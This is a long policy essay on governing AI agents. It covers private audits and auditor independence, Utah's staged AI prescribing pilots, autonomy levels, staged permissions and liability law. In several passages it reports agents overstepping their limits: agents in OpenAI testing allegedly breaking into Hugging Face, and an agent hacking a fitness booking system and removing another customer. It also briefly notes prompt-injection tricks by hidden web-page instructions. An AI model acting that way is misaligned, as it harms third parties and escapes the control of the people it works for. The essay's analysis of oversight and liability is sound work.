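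In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in and met a heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse its models. Ball would have these bodies certify the whole company rather than each model, because models change almost weekly, so a model's certificate would soon be out of date. He adds that the bodies could pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

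| | ARI | Hadfield | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers first | Government | Licensed private regulators | Authorised private bodies |
| Who writes the detailed requirements | Government | Each private regulator, to meet government-set outcomes | Each private body |
| Why developers take part | The law requires it | The law requires it | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Does passing protect a developer from lawsuits? | Never | Not part of the proposal | Yes, for misuse by customers |

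Ball's plan could start sooner than ARI's because the government would not have to build an inspectorate first. But it would grant developers legal protection before anyone knows whether the certificates mean much. The protection also covers only customer misuse, so it would give developers no extra incentive to have auditors check whether an agent might break into another company's computers during the developer's own tests.

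### Keeping auditors honest

Under all three plans, developers would at some stage choose who checks them, and they may prefer someone lenient. Suppose an auditor finds a serious failing and knows it will lose the client by reporting it. Hiding the failing keeps the client, but if the regulator finds out, the auditor loses its licence and all its clients. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore hide the failing unless the chance of being caught is higher than the client's share of its revenue. The regulator has to catch more than half of such cases if the client provides half the auditor's revenue, but only slightly more than a tenth if the client provides a tenth.

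ARI's revenue cap therefore makes the regulator's job easier, but it is hard to apply to auditors of frontier developers. If an auditor's only clients are five developers paying equal fees, each provides 20% of its revenue. A 10% cap would force the auditor to find other work, perhaps auditing businesses that deploy agents. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. ARI's second verifier, which the government assigns, also helps because the developer can't dismiss it and its findings may expose what the verifier the developer chose left out.

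Under Hadfield's proposal, the threat of losing a licence is also weaker if there are few auditors. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it were a licensed regulator and did poor work, a government might hesitate to suspend it, because nobody else could take over quickly.

### Whether to start with voluntary audits

The best argument for starting with voluntary audits is that they train people whom a law will later need. Between February and October 2026, METR went from a one-month pilot to having six people inside Anthropic. METR and the other evaluators have had to work out how to handle secrets, how to describe a redaction without revealing what it hides, and what to do when a company refuses access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, which Transluce will use to report its own. Apollo's pilot partly answers Cotra's complaint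 about vague claims, because OpenAI has set out four statements for Apollo to assess, including that training did not encourage models to undermine safeguards and that the models have not tried to do so during internal use.

Voluntary audits have also influenced the debate about regulation. NPR reports that METR's findings on research at Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field are now calling for rules on the practice.

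The case against outside audits is that the auditors depend on the companies' goodwill. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

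Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, and it told readers how much evidence was missing. But METR also concluded that the risk had been low, so the disagreement did not severely test its independence. A harder test will come when an auditor's finding would delay a valuable release.

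Money can also weaken auditors' independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also writes that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an audit.

Voluntary audits could also reduce the pressure for a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If officials share Sacks's view, auditors could work for years without ever getting the power to insist on access.

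Some of this dependence would be easy to remove without waiting for better science or a mature profession. A short law could require developers to send unredacted audit reports to a government office as well as to their own boards. It could also let auditors interview any employee in confidence, and forbid developers to end an audit because of what the auditor found. The government could place a few staff in the audit teams to train its own examiners, while private evaluators did most of the auditing.

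## Widening an agent's permissions in stages

The audits that began in 2026 cover companies that train frontier models. A travel company that gives one of those models a payment card is rarely audited, yet its choices largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. Some proposals therefore start with the companies that use agents. The travel company would at first let its agent search but not buy. After a few months without trouble, the agent could buy tickets that the customer had approved, and later it could buy refundable tickets under £200 without asking. At every stage, someone could stop the agent or withdraw a permission.

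A government can start granting permissions in stages before anyone agrees how to measure a model's capability, because an agent with no access to money can't overspend, whatever its test scores. It is harder to decide when a good record justifies the next permission, and Utah has been trying to work that out with medical prescriptions.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since 2024 Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax a state rule for one company at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

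Under one of these agreements, a company called Nolla Health is using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, in a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027. The software looks at photographs of an adult patient's face and at medical information, then chooses from a short list of approved treatments for the skin. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

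1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The AI office's general account of such pilots differs in the details. Two physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. To leave the first stage, the AI must match the physicians' judgment at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.

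The pilot can also return to an earlier stage. Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours about a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure, and physicians then return to approving everything. This is realistic because physicians are still involved in the pilot. Patients can ask to speak to one at any hour, free of charge, and every prescription goes out under a physician's licence.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal review.

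Doctors had already objected to an earlier pilot, in which AI from the startup Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages, when the AI would act without prior review.

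The health-law scholar Michelle Mello found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The published analysis also pointed to limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions of accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The analysis called for independent evaluation, and Utah has since said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals. The state will need them because about 40 new proposals are awaiting review, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board.

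### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no mistakes. If the software makes mistakes at a rate *p*, independently from one case to the next, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 wrong prescriptions per 1,000. With more cases and still no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

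| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for a mild skin treatment that the patient can stop using, but it would be far too high for an agent that moves money between bank accounts. Utah's AI office is sensibly less willing to allow a trial the worse the possible harm is and the harder it is to undo.

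An agent's record also has to cover the kinds of task the new permission would allow. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 renewals in total. Its list covered 192 drugs, so 250 renewals averaged little more than one per drug, and a few common medicines could have made up most of them. The office now requires 250 renewals within each group of medications. Similarly, a travel company would learn little from 500 domestic bookings about how its agent handles visas and connecting flights.

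Thresholds that allow some disagreement are easier to pass by luck. In a third pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements at most. An AI that disagreed with physicians in 3% of cases over the long run would still pass about one time in eight. The next 1,000 requests require more than 99% agreement, and the same AI would almost certainly fail that test. But physicians review those 1,000 cases after the prescriptions have gone out, so patients would be exposed to any mistakes before the review found them.

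Two physicians may reasonably choose different treatments, so a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has not necessarily found an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to compare the AI's disagreement rate with the rate at which human reviewers disagree among themselves. In Doctronic's early results, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but reviewers would also agree with the AI if they had stopped paying attention.

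If inattentive physicians notice only half of the agent's mistakes, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 6%, not 3%. A company could measure how many mistakes physicians catch by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. Without some such check, a high agreement rate is weak evidence for widening a permission.

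The sampling in the final stage can detect a sudden deterioration, but only slowly. Suppose Nolla treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. The software then makes about four mistakes a week, and each weekly sample has a one-in-three chance of including at least one. The physician takes three weeks on average to catch the first mistake, and by then about 12 patients have received the wrong treatment. An agent should therefore return to closer review whenever its developer replaces the underlying model, because its good record was achieved with the old model.

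### Five levels of autonomy

Utah negotiates each pilot separately, and each has its own drug list and benchmarks. A law for agents in general would need broader categories. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which tools and systems the agent can reach.

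| Level | How the agent works | Example | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does narrow tasks under close supervision | Searches three airline websites when asked | The user |
| 3–4 | Does broader tasks, with checks such as approval for payments | Plans a whole trip and asks before buying | Responsibility begins to move to the developer |
| 5 | Decides and acts with little human involvement | Books and rebooks trips on its own initiative | Mostly the developer |

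Interface generally treats the user as in charge up to level 3 and shifts more of the responsibility to the developer at levels 4 and 5. It counts everyone who builds the model or the software around it as a developer. As the user loses control, developers take on more of the duty to provide approval steps, activity records and an emergency stop. Users keep a duty to choose a suitable agent and set it up properly. Without that duty, they could deploy a level 5 agent carelessly and leave the developer responsible for everything.

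If level 5 brings heavier duties, a developer has a reason to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that needs approval before making a payment. Rules based on computing power lack this advantage, because adding an approval button doesn't reduce the developer's duties under them.

The levels are hard to measure, though, and Interface acknowledges that researchers still lack realistic benchmarks for autonomy. A user might move an agent from level 3 to level 5 by changing two settings, so the level has to be based on how the agent is configured, not on the model or the product name.

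Autonomy alone is also a poor measure of danger. A highly autonomous agent that sorts holiday photographs needs less supervision than Nolla's software, which does one narrow task but prescribes medicine. A regulator would do better to use autonomy levels to assign duties, and to set permissions based on what the agent can damage.

### What automated vehicles add

Automated cars are the usual precedent for widening permissions in stages. California began issuing permits for tests with a safety driver in 2014, and later added separate permits for tests without a driver and for public use. Because of the permits, the state knew who was testing and had a permission it could revoke. Companies had to report collisions, and in 2021 the federal road-safety regulator required crash reports nationwide.

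California used these powers in October 2023, after a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Within about three weeks, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator can act this quickly if it already has a permit to suspend, but it still depends on the company for much of the evidence.

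Britain then wrote the division of responsibility into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Interface explains, the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself. That responsibility falls on the company behind the system. The car must give adequate warning before handing control back. Under a 2018 act, insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act also requires the authorities to approve an automated vehicle before anyone uses it on the road.

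In theory, permits identify the companies, crash reports build up a record, and the record supports a permanent law. But the act was British, and the testing and crash reports came from the United States. Automated vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when Interface published its brief in April 2025, so there was little evidence that the act's liability rules worked. Britain had settled who would be responsible before it had much experience of its own. The precedent therefore supports early rules on responsibility at least as well as it supports waiting for a complete record.

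Staging is harder for agents than for cars. A regulator can confine a car to certain streets and speeds, but an agent with a browser can reach most of the internet. People usually notice a crash, whereas a traveller may never learn that an agent sent a passport scan to the wrong address. Just as crash reports are far more useful alongside the number of miles driven, a regulator would need the number of tasks agents completed as well as the number of failures, since ten unauthorised purchases in 1,000 bookings are much worse than ten in a million.

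The rule about warnings also applies well to agents. If an agent asks for approval 30 seconds before a fare expires, the traveller doesn't have time to check the booking and so has no real control over it.

### Rules aimed at agents

Utah could widen an AI agent's permissions in stages because it already restricted who may prescribe medicine. No comparable rule stops an AI travel agent from buying a ticket, so the state has no limit to relax. For most consumer agents, a government would have to impose limits before it could relax them in stages.

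Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would confine a consumer's agent to a documented permission that the user can withdraw. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would also have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity and interact with online platforms. Without such standards, an airline can't tell whether a traveller has authorised an agent to buy or only to look. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers agents' identity and security, among other subjects.

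Singapore has relied on guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start and to decide which actions need a person's approval. Companies can adopt the framework immediately and regulators can revise it easily, but a careless company can ignore it.

Unlike Utah, neither approach sets a test for moving from one stage to the next. Under Warner's bill the user decides how much to allow, and most users have no way of knowing how often an agent makes mistakes. Each traveller sees only a few of the thousands of bookings that a travel company can see. Companies could publish error rates for each kind of permission, so that users could see how often automatic payments go wrong before allowing them.

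Some scholars would build limits into the agent itself. The Regulatory Review describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit. It also reports Christoph Busch's warning that hidden instructions on a web page could trick an agent into buying something its user doesn't want. His warning is a good argument for limits that the agent can't change, such as a £200 spending cap that the bank enforces even when the agent has been fooled.

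### Permissions that widen by themselves

In Utah, widening an AI agent's permissions requires approval. The state must approve Doctronic's move to its second stage. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan, and the company's permission ends if nobody renews the agreement.

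People can give consumer agents more permissions with much less thought. A traveller who is tired of confirming small payments may tick a box marked "don't ask again", then connect a work calendar and later an email account. Each step is reasonable, but the traveller never decides whether one agent should have all three. Companies could make permissions expire after, say, 90 days, and show the user the full list before renewing them. They would have to keep these renewal requests rare, or people would approve them without reading them.

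Human approval of every action becomes impractical long before agents become common. Suppose a company runs 10,000 travel agents, each taking 50 actions a day. At 30 seconds per action, checking them all would take about 520 people working eight hours a day. If each agent made one payment a day and people checked only payments, about ten people would be enough. This is a strong reason to reserve human approval for consequential actions and let software enforce the other limits.

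Users could also approve a plan instead of each step. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review also covers, want agents to explain their plans before acting so that users can catch problems. Approving a plan would save time on a routine booking. It would help less if the cheap flight sold out halfway through, unless the agent had to stop whenever it departed from the plan.

Small losses allowed by each agent's limit can also add up to a large one. If one malicious web page fools all 10,000 agents, and each may spend £200 without asking, the customers could lose £2 million in a day. The company therefore needs a limit on total spending and a way to stop all the agents at once. A regulator that looked at one agent at a time would miss this risk, and a trial with 100 customers would not reveal it either.

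Staged permission also starts too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at OpenAI, and no customer had given them permission to do anything. A developer can apply the same method internally, giving a new model internet access or control of other software only after monitoring it closely for a time. But a law on how businesses and consumers use agents would not require developers to do this, and a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the limits.

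## Starting with liability

Liability can apply to accidents that limits on customers' agents don't cover. If an agent breaks into another company's computers while its developer is testing it, the victim may be able to sue, even though nobody has yet sold the agent or given it permission to act. The court can hear the case without a licensing system or an agreed capability threshold.

Liability doesn't require officials to know the right precaution in advance. A travel company that expects to pay for every ticket its agent wrongly buys can compare a spending cap with a better model and choose whichever prevents more loss for the money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes liability as a financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before release.

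### When lawsuits control risk well

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches on four factors: knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping suit, and administrative cost.

Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to favour liability, because companies tend to know more than officials do about their own products and what it would cost to make them safer. The travel company, for example, can see which bookings its customers complain about. Hacking ability is a harder case, because a government institute that tests several developers' models may understand the danger better than a business that buys one of them.

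Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to favour regulation over liability. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once the possible harm exceeds its assets, greater harm doesn't increase what it could lose in a lawsuit.

Regulation also has an advantage over liability when those who cause harm may escape being sued. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a shopping agent overcharges 10,000 customers by £3 each, they lose £30,000 in total, but probably none will sue alone. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that harms from AI are likely to be concentrated and traceable enough for liability to work well. His argument is plausible for a hacked company, which has technical staff and lawyers, but less so for a traveller whose passport scan went to the wrong address.

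Liability also usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts hear only cases in which somebody claims harm, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. Shavell concluded that neither approach was enough on its own for many serious risks and that society should often use both.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 500. Better monitoring costs 20 and reduces the chance to 4%. Expected harm falls from 50 to 20, so society saves 30 by spending 20, and the company should buy the monitoring.

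Under strict liability, a company that can pay in full will spend the 20, because its expected damages also fall by 30. A company with assets of 200 won't. It can never pay more than 200, so spending the 20 would reduce its expected damages by only 12, from 20 to 8.

| Company under strict liability | Expected damages saved by monitoring | Worth spending 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and always faces a suit | 30 | Yes |
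| Has assets of 200 and always faces a suit | 12 | No |
| Can pay in full but escapes suit half the time | 15 | No |
| Has assets of 200 and escapes suit half the time | 6 | No |

Under strict liability, the company has enough reason to install the monitoring only if its assets are at least 333. A rule requiring the monitoring would work for poorer companies too, but someone in government would have to know that the monitoring was worth 20, and an inspector would have to check that companies had installed it.

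Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company that can't pay damages in full. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so taking care saves it all of its expected damages. With assets of 250, a careless company expects to pay 25, which is more than monitoring costs. Under strict liability, monitoring would save the same company only 15, so it wouldn't monitor. But negligence has this advantage only if courts can work out which precautions were reasonable and whether the company took them, and they may struggle with both for AI agents.

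### Who wants lawsuits to lead

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new safety rules. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned a House committee against giving AI companies an exemption, saying that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

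David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks and Bessent both argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

The administration has also wanted to limit that liability. The Fulcrum summarises a White House policy framework from March 2026, which advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability and said developers should not answer for a third party's misuse of their tools. These positions make it hard to assign liability when an agent hacks a website to carry out an ordinary request, because the user has not clearly misused the agent and the developer did not tell it to hack anything.

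At a 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley also considered putting lawsuits first. He suggested simply letting people sue, arguing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a witness, replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Marcus recalls the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) and says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation. He compares AI with aviation, where an airline faces safety rules and can still be sued after a crash.

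Marcus is right that the two can work together, but Hawley had a good answer on delay. He said companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before a verdict. How strongly they respond depends on whether they think a claimant could win. If nobody knows how the law applies to agents, a company's lawyers may advise it to wait.

### What claimants would have to prove

Several proposals would make the law clearer, though they differ in whom a victim could sue and what the victim would have to show.

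Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the beginning of October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would hold both developers and operators (the people or businesses running an agent) criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had described his plan as covering reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the bill sets a lower standard than recklessness for developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

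Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, covers AI systems generally. Hawley's office compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds on which people could sue: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

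In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would apply strict liability to developing frontier AI, comparing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a similar model bill for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

| Approach | Main defendant | What the claimant has to show, besides harm |
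|---|---|---|
| Existing US law, as Bessent and Sacks prefer | Developer, deployer or user, depending on the facts | Usually negligence, or a defect if the court treats the AI as a product |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | It knew or should have known of the hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator | It knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
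| CLAIM Act | Developer | No lack of care required |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, and some deployers | Negligence, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Weil's proposal | Developer of a frontier model | No lack of care required |

Suppose the travel agent finds a flight sold out and hacks the airline's booking system to get a seat. Under the CLAIM Act, the airline could recover damages from the developer without showing that its safeguards were inadequate. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, it would have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable. Under the AI LEAD Act, it could show that the agent was defective instead of proving that the developer was careless. In practice the two arguments can be similar, because courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was available.

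Hawley and Murphy's use of "should have known" means that a developer cannot protect itself by never testing whether its agents can hack, as it could if only actual knowledge counted. However, criminal penalties for what a company should have known are unusually severe, and they could make staff reluctant to report near misses.

### Hacking without a hacker

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. Axios reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A person who did that deliberately could face prosecution, but it is much less clear whether anyone committed a crime when the agent did it.

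The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the company could say it did not know of the access at the time. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports of the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not consider charging such a case under the present law.

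The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He told Johnson that the first company to have such an accident could plead ignorance, but that after several accidents, companies know what their agents can do. This is a strong argument that another accident would be careless, perhaps reckless, but it is weaker as proof of intent, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats company liability under the act as an open question.

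A victim can still bring other claims. Ohm told senators that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices and state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, could both apply. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. But Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

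### Dividing responsibility

A company might also argue that an autonomous agent, rather than the company, caused the harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. The travel company could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose the wrong ticket on its own, but the customer would still have to show why the company was responsible.

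The legislature could pass AB 316 without settling any technical questions, and it applies to travel companies as well as frontier developers. But it does little for a victim who can't find out whether the model, the booking tool or the settings caused the mistake.

The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair a model. A hotel that never signed the contract can still sue the developer, but the developer may then demand the money back from the travel company. The developer then has less reason to fix the model, even though it is the company able to do so.

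The AI LEAD Act would shift more responsibility back to developers. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. This makes sense when the model caused the harm. But if the travel company gave its agent unlimited access to customers' cards, the easiest precaution was a spending cap, and the travel company was the one able to set it. A court would then have to decide whether removing a cap counts as a substantial modification.

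Courts may be less willing to blame the user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that sells an agent to save people time may struggle to argue that the user should have supervised every step. The case concerned published statements, though, and a court might expect more care from someone who authorised a payment.

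A law could let the victim recover the full amount from any company whose choices contributed to the harm, instead of deciding in advance whether the developer, deployer or user is liable. The companies could then divide the cost among themselves. The traveller wouldn't have to work out how the model and booking tool interact, but a small travel company might have to pay first and then sue a much richer developer.

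### What counts as reasonable care

Most American claimants will probably have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then need to show that a company had been careless in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its agent. Carelessness is hard to prove while people still disagree about what careful companies do.

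Suppose the travel company reviews 1% of its agent's bookings and misses a fault. A court can't easily say whether the company should have reviewed 5%. In medicine, an expert can describe what a competent doctor would have done, but an expert on AI booking agents would have few established practices to describe, and competitors might all be equally careless. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has done in computer security.

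Uncertain norms for AI are a good objection to negligence liability but not to strict liability, because under strict liability a court would not have to judge the company's precautions. Weil (2025) makes this argument in *The Case for AI Liability*, responding to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and argued that the norms for AI are too new to support relying on tort law.

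Maarten Herbosch, by contrast, thinks courts can manage by refining existing law, as they do in medical malpractice cases. He is persuasive about causation, because judges regularly use expert evidence to choose between possible causes of an injury. The comparison is less helpful on the standard of care, because medicine already had one long before it started using AI.

Fault may be easier to establish in some cases than it looks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. An agent that buys 40 tickets when a traveller asked for one is similar. But if the traveller asked for "a nice hotel near the centre" and the agent booked a noisy one, neither the agent nor the company is obviously at fault.

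Ordinary lawsuits can also create norms over time. Each judgment about monitoring or spending limits gives the next company a better idea of what a court expects. But courts can rule only on the cases people bring, and companies often settle, which compensates the victim but leaves other companies without a decision to follow. Agents may also have changed a lot by the time an appeal court rules. The Institute for Law & AI expects existing law to work well in some respects but warns that courts may be slow to respond in others, so it wants legislatures to act.

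Product liability is similarly uncertain. The Future of Life Institute says courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a chatbot case, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed. The court did not decide whether the developer had to pay. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026), Rossini still saw essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

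### Strict liability and very large harms

Strict liability is easier to justify for some agents than for others. The traditional rule covers activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take care. Training a model that could help someone attack a power station may qualify, but booking a hotel doesn't, and agents that do it are no longer uncommon. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a narrower rule that would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harms such as those from biological or chemical weapons. Ohm, by contrast, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers generally.

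Strict liability also affects choices that courts seldom examine in negligence cases, such as when to build a dangerous model. A developer that takes every known precaution may owe nothing for negligence, even if waiting would have been safer. Strict liability would make it pay for any harm the model still causes, so it may decide to wait. But companies would also pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which may discourage useful products.

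Neither rule works well when the harm is larger than any company could pay for. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes changes to hold companies responsible for catastrophic risks. In an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggested that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. A court could then make the company pay for the larger risk while the company still existed.

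For example, suppose one kind of accident usually does harm worth 10, but one time in 100 it does harm worth 100,000. The developer has assets of 5,000. The average harm is about 1,010 per accident, but the developer expects to pay only about 60, because a disaster would bankrupt it after it had paid 5,000. To make up the difference, a court would have to add punitive damages of about 960 each time such an accident did only minor harm.

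The idea directly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay, but a court would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster. If the true chance of disaster was one in 1,000, the extra charge should be only about a tenth as large. Experts assessing the Hugging Face break-in would probably disagree by at least a factor of ten. The method also does nothing about a disaster that happens without smaller accidents first, and it gives companies another reason to hide near misses.

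### Europe's two directives

The European Union planned to help victims prove fault as well as defects, but it completed only the law on defects. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a victim had shown that a company was at fault, the court would have presumed that this fault caused what the AI did, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

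The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. Constantin notes that it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to show carelessness.

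The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so liability will be weaker at first because claimants will have fewer such rules to rely on.

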